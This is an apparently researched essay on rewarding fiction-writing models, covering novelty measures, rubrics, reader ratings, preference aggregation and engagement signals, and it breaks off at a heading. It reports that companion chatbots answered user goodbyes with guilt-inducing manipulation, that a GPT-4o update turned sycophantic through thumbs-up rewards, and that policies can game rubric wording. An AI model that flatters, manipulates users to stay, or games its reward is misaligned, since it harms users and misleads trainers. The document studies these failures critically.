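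For each word in an expression, software finds the longest sequence of words immediately before it that also occurs in the collection, then checks how often the word follows that sequence there. If the sequence occurs 1,000 times and the word follows it 250 times, the word's probability is 0.25. An expression's perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities, so more unusual wording has higher perplexity. The perplexity is 4 if every word has a probability of 0.25, and 100 if every word has a probability of 0.01.

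*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure with the judgment of 26 professional writers. The writers closely read short passages, half from *New Yorker* fiction and half by language models, and made 8,618 annotations of individual expressions. They recorded whether each expression made sense on its own, fitted its context, and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria.

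Writers were more likely to find an expression creative if its wording was unusual, with the odds roughly doubling for each rise of one standard deviation in log perplexity. Yet they judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty not creative about 91% of the time. Creative phrases are rare in general, and the writers marked only about 7% of all the highlighted expressions as novel, but a trainer who rewarded every expression in that top quarter would still be wrong about nine times in ten.

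The measure also misses many creative expressions. About a quarter of those that someone judged creative had below-average perplexity. "Even when you're here, you're not here" uses ordinary words in an ordinary order, but a writer praised it for capturing the narrator's emotional distance from his partner. At the other extreme, GPT-5 described someone saying the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Hardly anyone has written that before, but the annotator said that it doesn't fit.

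Psychologists usually define creativity as novelty combined with appropriateness. Novelty alone is not enough, because far more of the possible new phrases are pointless than apt. Saakyan and colleagues divide appropriateness into whether a phrase makes sense on its own and whether it fits its context. "He tended at cloud finger" makes no sense in any context, while a sudden mention of sacrifice makes sense on its own but not at the end of a passage that has given no reason for it.

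Human writing showed no link between unusual wording and poor fit. In writing by OLMo-2, an open model, the odds that an expression fitted its context fell by almost 40% with each standard deviation increase in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is. For an older and smaller OLMo model, the odds fell by about 16%. The results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 were in the same direction, but with five passages from each model, they were too uncertain to be strong evidence. At least for the open models, rewarding rare word sequences would probably produce more phrases that don't fit their context.

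So a better reward would also have to score fit, which is hard to define because it depends on the kind of story. Kendall Walton's essay "Categories of Art", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, makes a similar point about art in general, using Picasso's *Guernica* as an example. It is violent and dynamic when seen as a painting, but someone from a culture where artists moulded the same design into differently shaped surfaces might find this flat version cold or dull. Similarly, the embarrassed chairs might be charming in a children's book about talking furniture. A scorer therefore has to identify what kind of story it is scoring before it can judge whether a phrase belongs.

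Language models can already help with part of this. Saakyan and colleagues asked several models to pick out the expressions that writers had marked. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's picks that were right with the share of marked expressions it found (100 is perfect). Given a few examples, GPT-5 scored about 41 for novel expressions, against 9.6 for random picks, and about 13.5 for expressions that didn't fit, against 2.3. A reward built from these two abilities would detect novelty fairly well but miss most expressions that don't fit.

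### The case for better experts

Sun still sees hope for rubrics despite the exclamation marks. She argues that AI companies could choose a more sophisticated expert, rather than a philistine, to write them. She thinks the difficulty of evaluating writing may be easier to overcome than the other two obstacles she identifies: the companies' commercial priorities and the models' lack of real-life experience.

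The 14 questions partly support Sun. They came from people who know fiction, and they separated professional stories from weak generated ones far better than any count of punctuation could. But she also writes that the human experts and the LLM judges in that study reached high levels of consensus, and takes this as evidence that a model can already evaluate stories. The paper's results instead show that the questions were almost useless to the models of 2023. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 answered the same questions about the same 48 stories, after listing relevant details from each one. Their agreement with the majority of the experts averaged 0.016, 0.035 and −0.006, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. GPT-4's best result on any single question was 0.31, for clichés.

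Sibley's distinction plausibly explains this. The experts had written down aesthetic terms such as "earned", "appropriate" and "sophisticated", which identify what to assess, but a judge still needs taste to assess it. A better rubric can clarify these terms with examples and explanations, but can't turn them into plain rules without repeating the exclamation-mark mistake. The judge's quality therefore matters as much as the rubric's, and newer models may well be better judges. The judge matters even more when trainers use rubric scores as rewards, because a policy can learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion.

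Experts could apply the rubric themselves, but Chakrabarty and colleagues put the cost at $20 per story and the time at about 30 minutes. At that rate, scoring the 512,000 stories in the run described earlier would cost about $10 million and take about 256,000 hours. A more realistic plan is to have experts score a few hundred stories and use their scores to check a cheaper judge, including on pairs that are close in quality.

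Choosing the experts who write the criteria deserves as much care as wording them. A rubric for the bad-week story should probably come from editors and regular readers of comic novels, romances or cosy mysteries, because literary writers would be describing what makes a different kind of story good. Sun wrote a rubric for one person. She taught Claude her own taste, using her past writing and her goals, and found the resulting editor as good as many human editors she had worked with. Before that, Claude's feedback used to include advice to remove casual language, which the customized version treats as part of her voice. She can also ignore any comment she thinks is wrong, whereas a policy in training is updated on every score it gets.

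## What readers' ratings of stories measure

A trainer can ask people how good a story is instead of using a list of criteria. Their ratings depend partly on the story, but also on who is rating, what the raters believe about the author and how long they spend reading. Any of these other factors can affect ratings more than whether a person or a machine wrote the story.

### Experts and the public disagree

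In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) had three kinds of judge rate the same stories. They gave 60 members of the public and 60 language models three cue words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and asked for a creative story of at most five sentences that avoided the obvious plot. Removing stories that were too short or too long left 431.

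The experts were two graduate psychology students with creative-writing experience, who scored all 431 stories for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness. Ninety-six members of the public rated 273 of the stories, with five people reading each one. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 rated all 431.

In a study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, the public and the language models rated the AI stories as more creative than the human ones. The experts' ratings mostly agreed with automatic measures of novelty, surprise and diversity, on which the human stories scored higher. Linguistic complexity, such as the number of words, influenced the ratings of the public and the models, while complexity of meaning influenced those of the experts.

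The three groups also differed in how consistently their members scored the stories. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the language models reached 0.86 to 0.94 on the four qualities, the experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across everything they judged, and the public from 0.43 to 0.71. A trainer who chose the most consistent judges would therefore choose the models, whose scores partly reward length, and would repeat the exclamation-mark mistake.

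Ratings from two psychology students are weak evidence about experts in general, and they may also be biased. The students also had to guess whether a person or an AI had written each story, and they were much better at this than the public, so they may have given lower creativity scores to stories they suspected were AI-generated. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the automatic measures, which such suspicions can't affect, gave results in the same direction. The professionals who applied the 14 yes-or-no questions also ranked human fiction far higher, although they were comparing it with stories from weaker models. Experts can also change their minds, as they did about models fine-tuned on a single author's books.

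In 2024, Porter and Machery gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. People identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly less often than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, and generally preferred the imitations. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence. The poet Jon Stone, in a reply in Cambridge Writing Centre's *AI Poetry Study* (2024), wasn't particularly worried that the participants had been fooled. He pointed out that showing AI to be an adequate replacement for poets would take much more testing.

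Trainers may not always need to hire experts. If the goal is to please people who rarely read poetry, those people are the best judges of whether they enjoyed it. But trainers need to ask them about enjoyment directly, because someone who gives a wordy five-sentence story a high mark for "creativity" may not have liked it or want to read another. The wording of the question can even reverse a ranking. In *How Creative is AI writing*, Asano and Bastos asked 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing to rank alternative endings to Japanese stories. The endings that humans and AI had produced together ranked first for quality and last for originality.

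### Many readers, few stories

The best-known 2026 comparison of human and AI stories is *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. They took three stories from literary magazines and collections and had ChatGPT write a counterpart to each. In the first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of the six stories. Sears and Weisberg told some readers that the author was a person and others that it was an AI, not always truthfully, then asked how good and how absorbing the story was.

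AI stories scored 6% higher than human ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026). Readers also gave higher scores to stories they believed a person had written, whoever the real author was. AI stories falsely labeled as human therefore scored highest.

With 1,682 readers, the average ratings for these six stories are fairly precise, but three pairs of stories are too few to support a claim about AI stories in general. Even if the AI version had won in all three pairs, that would happen one time in eight if each were a coin toss. Testing the general claim better would require more pairs, such as another thirty, rather than another thousand readers.

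Appel, Malecki and colleagues used many more texts. Their 380 readers rated stories from a set of 100 by students and 100 by ChatGPT. The two groups of stories did not differ in rated novelty or entertainment, but readers felt less transported by the AI stories. Readers therefore found ChatGPT's stories more absorbing than published authors' in one study and less absorbing than students' in the other, which is hard to explain if the ratings measure writing skill alone.

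Part of the explanation may be that published literary stories take more effort to read. In TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi. Wyniki nowego badania*, a Polish report on the study, Weisberg says that AI texts tend to be clearer and more direct. She adds that the AI versions usually stated the main message outright, while the human authors let readers infer it from what the characters said and did. A participant who reads a story once for a small fee will probably appreciate being told what it means, but might find that irritating in a novel they had chosen themselves.

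In two further experiments, people read one human and one AI story without labels and tried to tell which was which. The 481 people in one experiment were right 51.97% of the time, about the same as chance. The 424 people in the other were right only 39.93% of the time. Random guessing by 424 people would nearly always be right between 45% and 55% of the time, so these readers perceived a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it. People with more experience with AI tools tended to do better, but those who reported more expertise in fiction didn't.

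### What readers believe about the author

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, isolated the effect of the author label by keeping the texts the same. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They chose 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in the same styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models picked the version they thought better matched each style, such as "Cockney" or "Dream". One group saw no authors' names, another saw the correct names, and a third saw them swapped.

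| What the judges saw | People choosing GPT-4's version | Language models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| No author | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct authors | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped authors | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions, choosing them 5.3 percentage points more often than an even split. Swapping the labels shifted their choices by 13.7 points, more than twice that margin. The language models' choices shifted by 34.3 points, and all 13 models reacted more strongly than people did. The shift persisted when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't account for it. In a second study, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, and their choices shifted by 25.8 points.

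The task was to match a style, which is narrower than enjoying a story, but the effect also appears in more ordinary fiction. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave people identical human-written stories under different labels. Readers were less transported by a contemporary story when they thought an AI had written it, though the effect was smaller for science fiction. Justin Berg, one of the researchers in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, calls the penalty "sticky". His team tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty.

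Hiding the author from raters makes sense when the aim is to compare two texts, but a blind rating can miss part of how a story affects a reader who knows a model wrote it. For example, someone who asks a model for a story after a bad week may be less moved by it because nobody lived through what it describes.

The 2024 study *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* suggests that knowing who wrote a story can substantially change how readers rate it. Participants first told a personal story of their own. Without being told who wrote what they read, they felt more empathy for a new story ChatGPT had based on theirs than for a real person's story that the study's system had found for them, with average scores of 4.30 and 3.96. When they knew who had written each story, the averages were 4.02 and 3.93, and the difference was no longer statistically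 significant. A trainer who used only the first pair of scores would overestimate ChatGPT's advantage with readers who know the source.

Readers' ratings can also differ from their behavior. Abel and Johnson had people read the first half of an AI story, then asked them to rate it and to say how much of their pay they would give up, or how long they would spend on a dull transcription task, to read the rest. People who knew that an AI had written the story rated it lower, but they offered about as much money and time as people who didn't know. So knowing that an AI wrote a story may affect what readers think they ought to say about it more than how much they want to read the rest.

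A label that lowers every story's rating by one point does no harm in GRPO training, because GRPO scores each story relative to its group and the advantages stay the same. The label does matter in preference pairs that compare a human text with a model's, because it lowers only one of the two ratings.

A penalty for *seeming* artificial doesn't cancel out either. Suppose two stories are equally good, but one has several dashes and a "not only X but also Y" sentence. Weisberg mentions both as signs that experienced users recognise. Raters who notice them give that story a lower score, so training makes the dashes rarer and the ratings improve, although the stories are no better.

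### An unproven accusation

Prize juries rate stories too, normally assuming that a person wrote them. In 2026, readers online claimed that AI had generated three of the five winning entries in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, whose winners appear in the magazine *Granta*. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that an AI-detection tool supported the accusation and that a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. This evidence doesn't establish that any of the three writers used AI.

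When an AI detector agrees with readers who suspect that AI wrote a story, its agreement may add less evidence than it appears to. These readers often point to smooth, balanced phrasing, and if the detector reacts to the same phrasing, both judgments rest on the same evidence. Some people also write that way, and more may as they read more AI text. Still, people who know AI systems well are better than others at spotting AI text, so their suspicions count as some evidence.

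The case complicates the use of readers' ratings in training whether or not the accusation is right. If it is right, experienced judges gave top marks to machine fiction they thought a human had written, much as the readers in *Bot or not* did. If it is wrong, readers are now marking down human writers for a style they associate with machines, and ratings collected from these readers will include that penalty.

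### A minute and a half with a story

Most of these experiments use very short texts because reading takes time. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a blind test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words, each perhaps a minute and a half long to read. The human stories were by Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who have sold about 15 million books between them. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers couldn't reliably identify the AI stories and preferred them to the human ones.

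Lawrence (2025) argues that humans would have clearly won with novellas of 20,000 words, although he admits that he couldn't have found enough authors or readers for them. He also suggests that very short fiction is a poor test of what his voters like, because they are novel readers and good stories are harder to tell at shorter lengths. In his earlier round, two years before, six of the eight stories scored three stars or less. His prediction about novellas is untested, but it is worth taking seriously because a story can hint at a secret in its first paragraph, and a reader who stops after 350 words never learns whether the author had one in mind.

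The *New York Times* ran an even shorter test in 2026, a quiz with five pairs of brief passages. Each pair contained an extract from a well-known writer and a version by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Claude had seen the extract and been told to write its own version in its own voice. Only 35% of quiz takers preferred Carl Sagan's passage on science and spirituality to Claude's.

Some people who took the quiz objected that the format favoured Claude, which wrote each passage to stand alone, while the human passages came from books. The extract from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* quotes "the judge" without explaining who he is, and a reader who doesn't know the novel can't tell whether to trust him. Sagan's extract was also far from his best, and it lost to a Claude passage that in effect paraphrased one of his strongest. Claude's passage mentioned the calcium in our bones, which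 echoes a much more famous passage by Sagan about the calcium in our teeth.

Another objection was that a short passage can hint at a revelation the writer never has to supply. In response to a passage from Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall*, Claude described a man whose letters carry a surface meaning, a true meaning and a third meaning "hidden even from himself". That might be an excellent line in a novel if later chapters revealed what he was hiding, but quiz readers judge it without seeing any later chapters. Training on ratings of short passages would reward the model for hinting at such revelations and give it no reason to write them.

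The quiz is still useful evidence about short passages for a trainer who wants better paragraphs. Many people who took it preferred Claude's passages, and some had good reasons, such as finding Claude's scene of a boy and his grandfather by a ruined church more vivid than McCarthy's abstractions.

Raters who read only one or two stories also can't object to repetition across the whole set. In the AI stories that Ismayilzada and colleagues collected, the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared twice. Each AI story might have deserved its score when read alone, but someone who read all of them would have tired of the phrase long before the end.

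### When readers want different stories

Even if the raters are the intended readers, know what they're reading, and finish every story, their ratings can mislead because training usually combines them into one score per story.

Suppose readers rank three stories for people who have had a bad week. A is the comic heist, B is a gentle story about a village bakery, and C is the novella about clearing out the late father's workshop. Forty percent of readers rank them A, B, C, and another 40% rank them C, B, A. The remaining 20% like B best, with half putting A second and half putting C second.

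Against story A, the bakery story (B) gets 60% of the votes, from the 40% of readers who like C best and the 20% who like B best. It also gets 60% against C, from the 40% who like A best and the same 20%. A and C split the votes evenly. A Bradley-Terry model, which converts choices into strengths, fits these figures exactly with strengths of 0 for A and C and 0.41 for B. So the bakery story gets the highest reward although only 20% of readers like it best.

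Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). When the data leaves out something that affects people's choices, such as who is choosing, standard preference learning ranks the options by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that orders options by their average share of the vote against each of the others. Here B averages 60% and the others 45%.

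If raters compare every pair of stories equally often, ranking the stories by their best-fitting strengths gives the same order as ranking them by observed win rate. This is because the best-fitting strengths make each story's predicted average win rate equal its observed one, and a stronger story always has a higher predicted win rate than a weaker one.

Reinforcement then amplifies B's modest lead. If the policy starts out equally likely to write each of the three stories, the exact solution with the KL penalty (which keeps the policy near its starting point) gives B a probability of 43% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.1, where the penalty is much weaker. At β = 0.1, almost all readers get the bakery story, although 80% of them would have preferred a different one.

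Whether this is a bad outcome depends on how much readers like their second choice, which their choices don't record. Suppose a reader's favourite is worth 10 to her and her least favourite 0. If her second choice is worth 9, giving everybody the bakery averages 9.2 and giving everybody the heist averages 4.9, so the bakery is a very good compromise. If her second choice is worth only 1, the bakery averages 2.8 and the heist 4.1. The rankings are identical in both cases, so the trainer couldn't learn which case applies from any number of extra comparisons of this kind.

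The Borda count also depends on which stories are in the comparison. Imagine that 55% of readers prefer story X to story Y, so X gets the higher reward. The trainer then adds Z, a clumsy draft of Y that everyone likes less than Y. The 55% rank the stories X, Y, Z, and the other 45% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 55% against each of the others. Y wins 45% against X and 100% against Z, an average of 72.5%, so Y now gets the highest reward even though no reader's preference between X and Y has changed. In the same way, a dataset with many weak comedies and few weak tragedies could tilt the reward towards good comedies.

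Star ratings can also hide disagreement, because a story that divides readers can average the same three stars as one that everyone finds acceptable. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each text instead of a single number, so that a wide range would flag the divisive story. The trainer can then see that readers disagree, but still needs to know which of those readers is asking for a story.

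### A reward for each reader

A natural alternative to a single reward is to find out what each reader prefers. In the example, the trainer could ask each reader whether she would rather have the heist or the workshop novella, and give her the one she picks. Then 80% of readers would get their favourite, compared with 20% under the single reward. The other 20% would get their second choice, and nobody would get her least favourite.

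Real tastes are messier, but some evidence suggests they are predictable. For *LiteraryTaste* (2025), Chung and colleagues had 60 people each choose between the texts in 100 pairs of short creative pieces. Their tastes diverged, and fine-tuned models predicted personal choices with 75.8% accuracy and collective ones with 67.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Treating people as individuals therefore improved the predictions, although they were still wrong about a quarter of the time. People's descriptions of their own tastes were of limited use in predicting their choices, so a questionnaire about favourite genres probably can't replace the comparisons.

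A less demanding approach is to sort raters into groups and learn one reward per group. Chakraborty and colleagues did this in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), then trained a single policy to do as well as possible for whichever group was worst off. In their tests, which weren't about fiction, minority groups' win rates rose by over 33% without a loss for the majority. But in the example with the heist and the novella, this rule would still select the bakery story, because it is the only one that is nobody's least favourite. The rule protects readers from the worst result, but giving them their favourite requires a policy with information about the reader.

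Personal rewards need far more data. One reader can compare a hundred pairs of short pieces in an evening, but a hundred pairs of stories that take ten minutes each would take her more than 33 hours. Dividing the 4,000 or so screenwriters' pairs described earlier into ten groups would leave about 400 for each, and a reward model trained on so few would make more mistakes for a policy to exploit. Methods that infer a new reader's taste from a handful of her choices need less data from her, but only if she resembles people already in the data.

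A reward based on one reader's past choices can also fail when what she wants changes. Someone who chose comedies for a year may want a literary novella in the week after a funeral, but a system that learned from her history would offer another comedy. Asking her what she wants each time is the simplest protection, even if people describe their tastes badly. It won't help with books she doesn't yet know she would love, because neither her answers nor her past choices include them.

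## Engagement as a reward for entertainment

Asking readers what they want takes up their time, and their answers can be wrong. Data on what people do, which companies call engagement, is easier to collect. Entertainment companies' software already records how long people read and how often they return, bookshops record sales, and websites count upvotes. Engagement has an advantage over ratings, because people may rate a story highly to be polite, but few would finish a long novel for that reason. But people also stay up reading things they later wish they had put down, and the software records this in the same way as reading they don't regret.

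### Training on what chat users did

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company turned its users' behaviour into a reward. The chatbot, GPT-J, was far weaker than today's models, but the company tested the reward on tens of thousands of users.

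They first fine-tuned the chatbot on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland. Then they labelled its past replies as good or bad in three ways:

- continuation: a reply was good if the user kept chatting afterwards, so the last reply or last few replies of every conversation were bad
- regeneration: a reply was bad if the user pressed the button that asks for a different one
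- stars: a reply was good if the user gave it enough stars out of four (the app asked for ratings on 5% of replies)

A small reward model learned to predict one of these labels from the reply and the recent conversation. To raise the predicted score, Irvine and colleagues chose best-of-N sampling, which is simpler than reinforcement learning and doesn't change the chatbot itself. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

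In live tests lasting about twelve hours, the company randomly assigned some users to the chatbot with a reward model and others to the same chatbot without one. Reward models trained on 12 million examples made conversations longer by an average of 51% with the continuation label and 21% with the regeneration label. A further test followed separate groups of new users for thirty days. The table gives the changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

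| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The first label lengthened conversations most but did the least to bring people back. A company that chose among the three reward models by conversation length would have missed more than half of the available gain in returning users. The margins of error on the last column are about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two labels is probably real, but the advantage of combining them over regeneration alone is less certain.

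Star ratings were less useful. Of the replies that users rated, 84% got the full four stars, and a reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars barely changed the length of conversations. One that predicted whether it would get three or more made them about 10% longer. Avoiding bad replies apparently mattered more than finding the best ones, which is another reason to use an incomplete measure as a minimum standard.

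User behaviour also depends on things other than the text. Irvine and colleagues found that delaying each reply by one second made conversations 3% shorter, and delaying it by two seconds made them 6% shorter. A slower model could therefore score lower on engagement than a faster one even if it wrote better stories.

The continuation label scores whatever came last as a failure, which is a particular problem for stories. If a story ends well and the reader goes to sleep, its final page gets a zero, while a story that never resolves anything earns credit every time she asks what happens next. Training on this label would probably make endings rarer. A better label for fiction would be whether the reader comes back for another story later in the week, regardless of what she does right after the ending.

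### Why more reading can mean less benefit

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine when this kind of assumption fails. In their example, a party guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A well-meaning host who concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl may not be helping the guest.

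The model divides a person into an impulsive part, system 1, and a considered part, system 2, and treats system 2's preferences as the ones that count. It was designed for social media but applies equally well to a serial with short chapters. While the reader is still interested, each chapter is worth v on average to system 2. To read it, she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing, such as sleeping. After each chapter, she stays interested with probability q.

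If system 2 were in full control, she would read 1/(1 − q) chapters on average and then stop. But after any chapter there is a probability p that system 1 starts the next one before system 2 has a say. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". It adds p/(1 − p) chapters on average after her interest has run out, and each of these costs her W and gives her nothing. So, as long as she opens the serial at all,

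chapters read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to five versions of a serial, with W set to 1.

| Version | v | q | p | Chapters read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| With cliffhangers | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| With stronger cliffhangers | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6 | 0 |
| With a plot that holds her interest longer | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
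| Padded | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The second and fourth versions both keep her reading for five chapters, but one halves her benefit and the other raises it by a quarter. A company that sees only reading time can't tell them apart. The padded version gets the most reading time, and none of it is impulsive. She wants to know how the story ends, so she reads ten thin chapters, although four good ones would have given her twice the benefit.

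If the cliffhangers get any stronger than in the third version, her net benefit becomes negative. System 2 decides whether to start, so she stops opening the serial. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximizes use leaves the user with no net benefit. As the platform increased moreishness, it would see use climb steadily until people suddenly quit.

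A chapter that is hard to put down is often a better chapter. When that is true, training a model to increase reading time can also benefit readers for a while, but later in training, reading time can keep rising without further benefit. Whether a trainer can rely on reading time therefore depends on which kinds of story the model can write and how far training has already gone.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at the number of visits as well as their length, since system 2 controls the decision to visit. Longer sessions with fewer visitors are a bad sign. Chai's reward models do fairly well on this test, because more users came back under all three labels. The continuation label led to long sessions but a smaller gain in returning users, which would make sense if some of the extra chatting was impulsive. Another possible explanation is that regeneration is a clearer sign of a bad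 reply.

The test is only as reliable as its assumption that people think carefully before deciding to visit. Someone who opens an app because of a notification at midnight hasn't given the decision much thought. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out habits, which they say may play a major role in overconsumption.

### Keeping people after they say goodbye

A person's considered preference is fairly easy to observe when she says she is leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens next in companion apps, whose chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support. They tested six popular apps, including Chai's. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye.

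In an audit of 1,200 goodbyes, chatbots answered 37% with an emotionally manipulative reply. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the chatbot claimed to have taken that day. The audit covered only what the chatbots wrote, so it can't show whether developers asked for these tactics or the models learned them in training.

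De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased people's engagement after they said goodbye by up to 14 times, presumably from a low base, since most people have little to add after a goodbye. Curiosity and anger at the chatbot for pressuring them explained the increase, but enjoyment didn't. Chai's continuation label can't distinguish these motives from enjoyment, so a reply that provokes a user to type "I said I'm going" still counts as good.

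Using curiosity to keep people engaged is harder to judge than using anger, because novelists use curiosity too. Many readers have stayed up late to find out what happens next and been grateful to the author. The companion apps' use of curiosity seems worse mainly because the person had already said she wanted to stop, and because a selfie is a poor reward for staying.

In the last experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to quit the app and more likely to criticise it to others. Needy or coercive wording had the worst effects. These effects come later than the extra messages, so a twelve-hour test of conversation length would capture the benefit to the company but miss most of the harm.

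### A thumbs-up for agreeing

The thumbs-up button in ChatGPT is partly a rating and partly a behaviour, since users choose which replies to rate. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

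A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation of the update. OpenAI trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This made the replies overly supportive but insincere. In its own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also conceded that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

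According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the thumbs-up reward had weakened the influence of OpenAI's other reward models. Some testers thought the new model seemed slightly off, but users in live comparisons liked it, and OpenAI released it. The live comparisons weren't much of an independent check, because they shared the thumbs-up data's main weakness of recording how people felt about a reply soon after reading it.

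A model has many chances to make the same mistake when writing fiction. Suppose a user asks for a story based on a quarrel with her sister. She will probably give a thumbs-up that evening to a version in which the sister is wrong about everything. If the sister has one good argument, the story may annoy the user at first, but she may still be thinking about it at the weekend. OpenAI's account suggests that the thumbs-up was a problem because it had too much weight, so it might still be useful as a small part of a reward.

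### The same story, again and again

Companies rarely publish what people do with their chatbots, but one public dataset gives some idea of how people use them for fiction. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a language model to classify the 573,453 English conversations, and the model's labels closely matched their own on a sample of 300. They found that 34% of the conversations involved a request for fiction. Of these, 49% were for fan fiction and 27% were sexually explicit.

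Two percent of the users who asked for fiction accounted for over 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share of conversations fell from 34% to 7.1%. The service was also free and needed no account, so its users may not resemble ChatGPT users in general.

The most active users repeated their requests most often. Among people with at least two fiction conversations, about 42% of opening requests were repeats or near-repeats of their own earlier ones. The figure was 69% for the most active 2% and 85% for the top ten. One person began the same fan-fiction scene thousands of times over several months. Another asked for dozens of versions of a time-travel story about a news editor named Meredith Lexington, changing small details such as whether she buys a scarf or whether the scarf is magical.

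Perhaps these people know what they enjoy. Their requests were long and specific, with a median of 103 words, and many asked for familiar plots and happy endings. Gupta and colleagues point out that researchers often mark generated stories down for being predictable, although predictability is part of what readers of romance and erotica want. Repetition is common with human-written books too. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of audiobook listeners in which one person played Stieg Larsson's *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* trilogy over and over, for more than five hours a day on average. If these people do know what they enjoy, the logs are better evidence of taste than a literary expert's rubric.

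The logs could instead be a record of compulsion. Gupta and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to be "extremely addicted" to AI story generators and had just spent a whole week using them, but who said in the post's title that they enjoyed neither writing nor reading. A reward based on use would give that week a high score.

People could also produce the same logs by asking again because no version was quite right. The user with thousands of scenes often restarted from an identical request, then eventually copied part of a reply into a longer request and continued from there. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the user had got a version worth keeping. If so, asking again sometimes meant the last story had failed, which is the assumption behind Chai's regeneration label. But a reader who enjoyed the first version and wants another sends the same request. Building on a reply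 looks like a better sign of approval than asking again or staying longer.

Gupta and colleagues say they would have to talk to users to know for sure whether they enjoyed this. Each reading is probably right about some people, just as some people escape into fiction for pleasure and others to keep bad feelings away. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest some ways to tell which is more common. A company can insert a pause, and if many people leave once they have a chance to think, the content is probably moreish. It can offer optional limits and watch whether more people switch them on as training proceeds. It can also survey people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the stories are good but hard to stop reading.

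Whatever users' motives are, a trainer has to decide how much weight to give each user. A reward model trained on every fiction conversation in this dataset would learn mostly from 2% of the users. Weighting users equally would fix that, but it would give someone who tried the service once as much influence as someone who knows exactly what she wants.

### Popularity and luck

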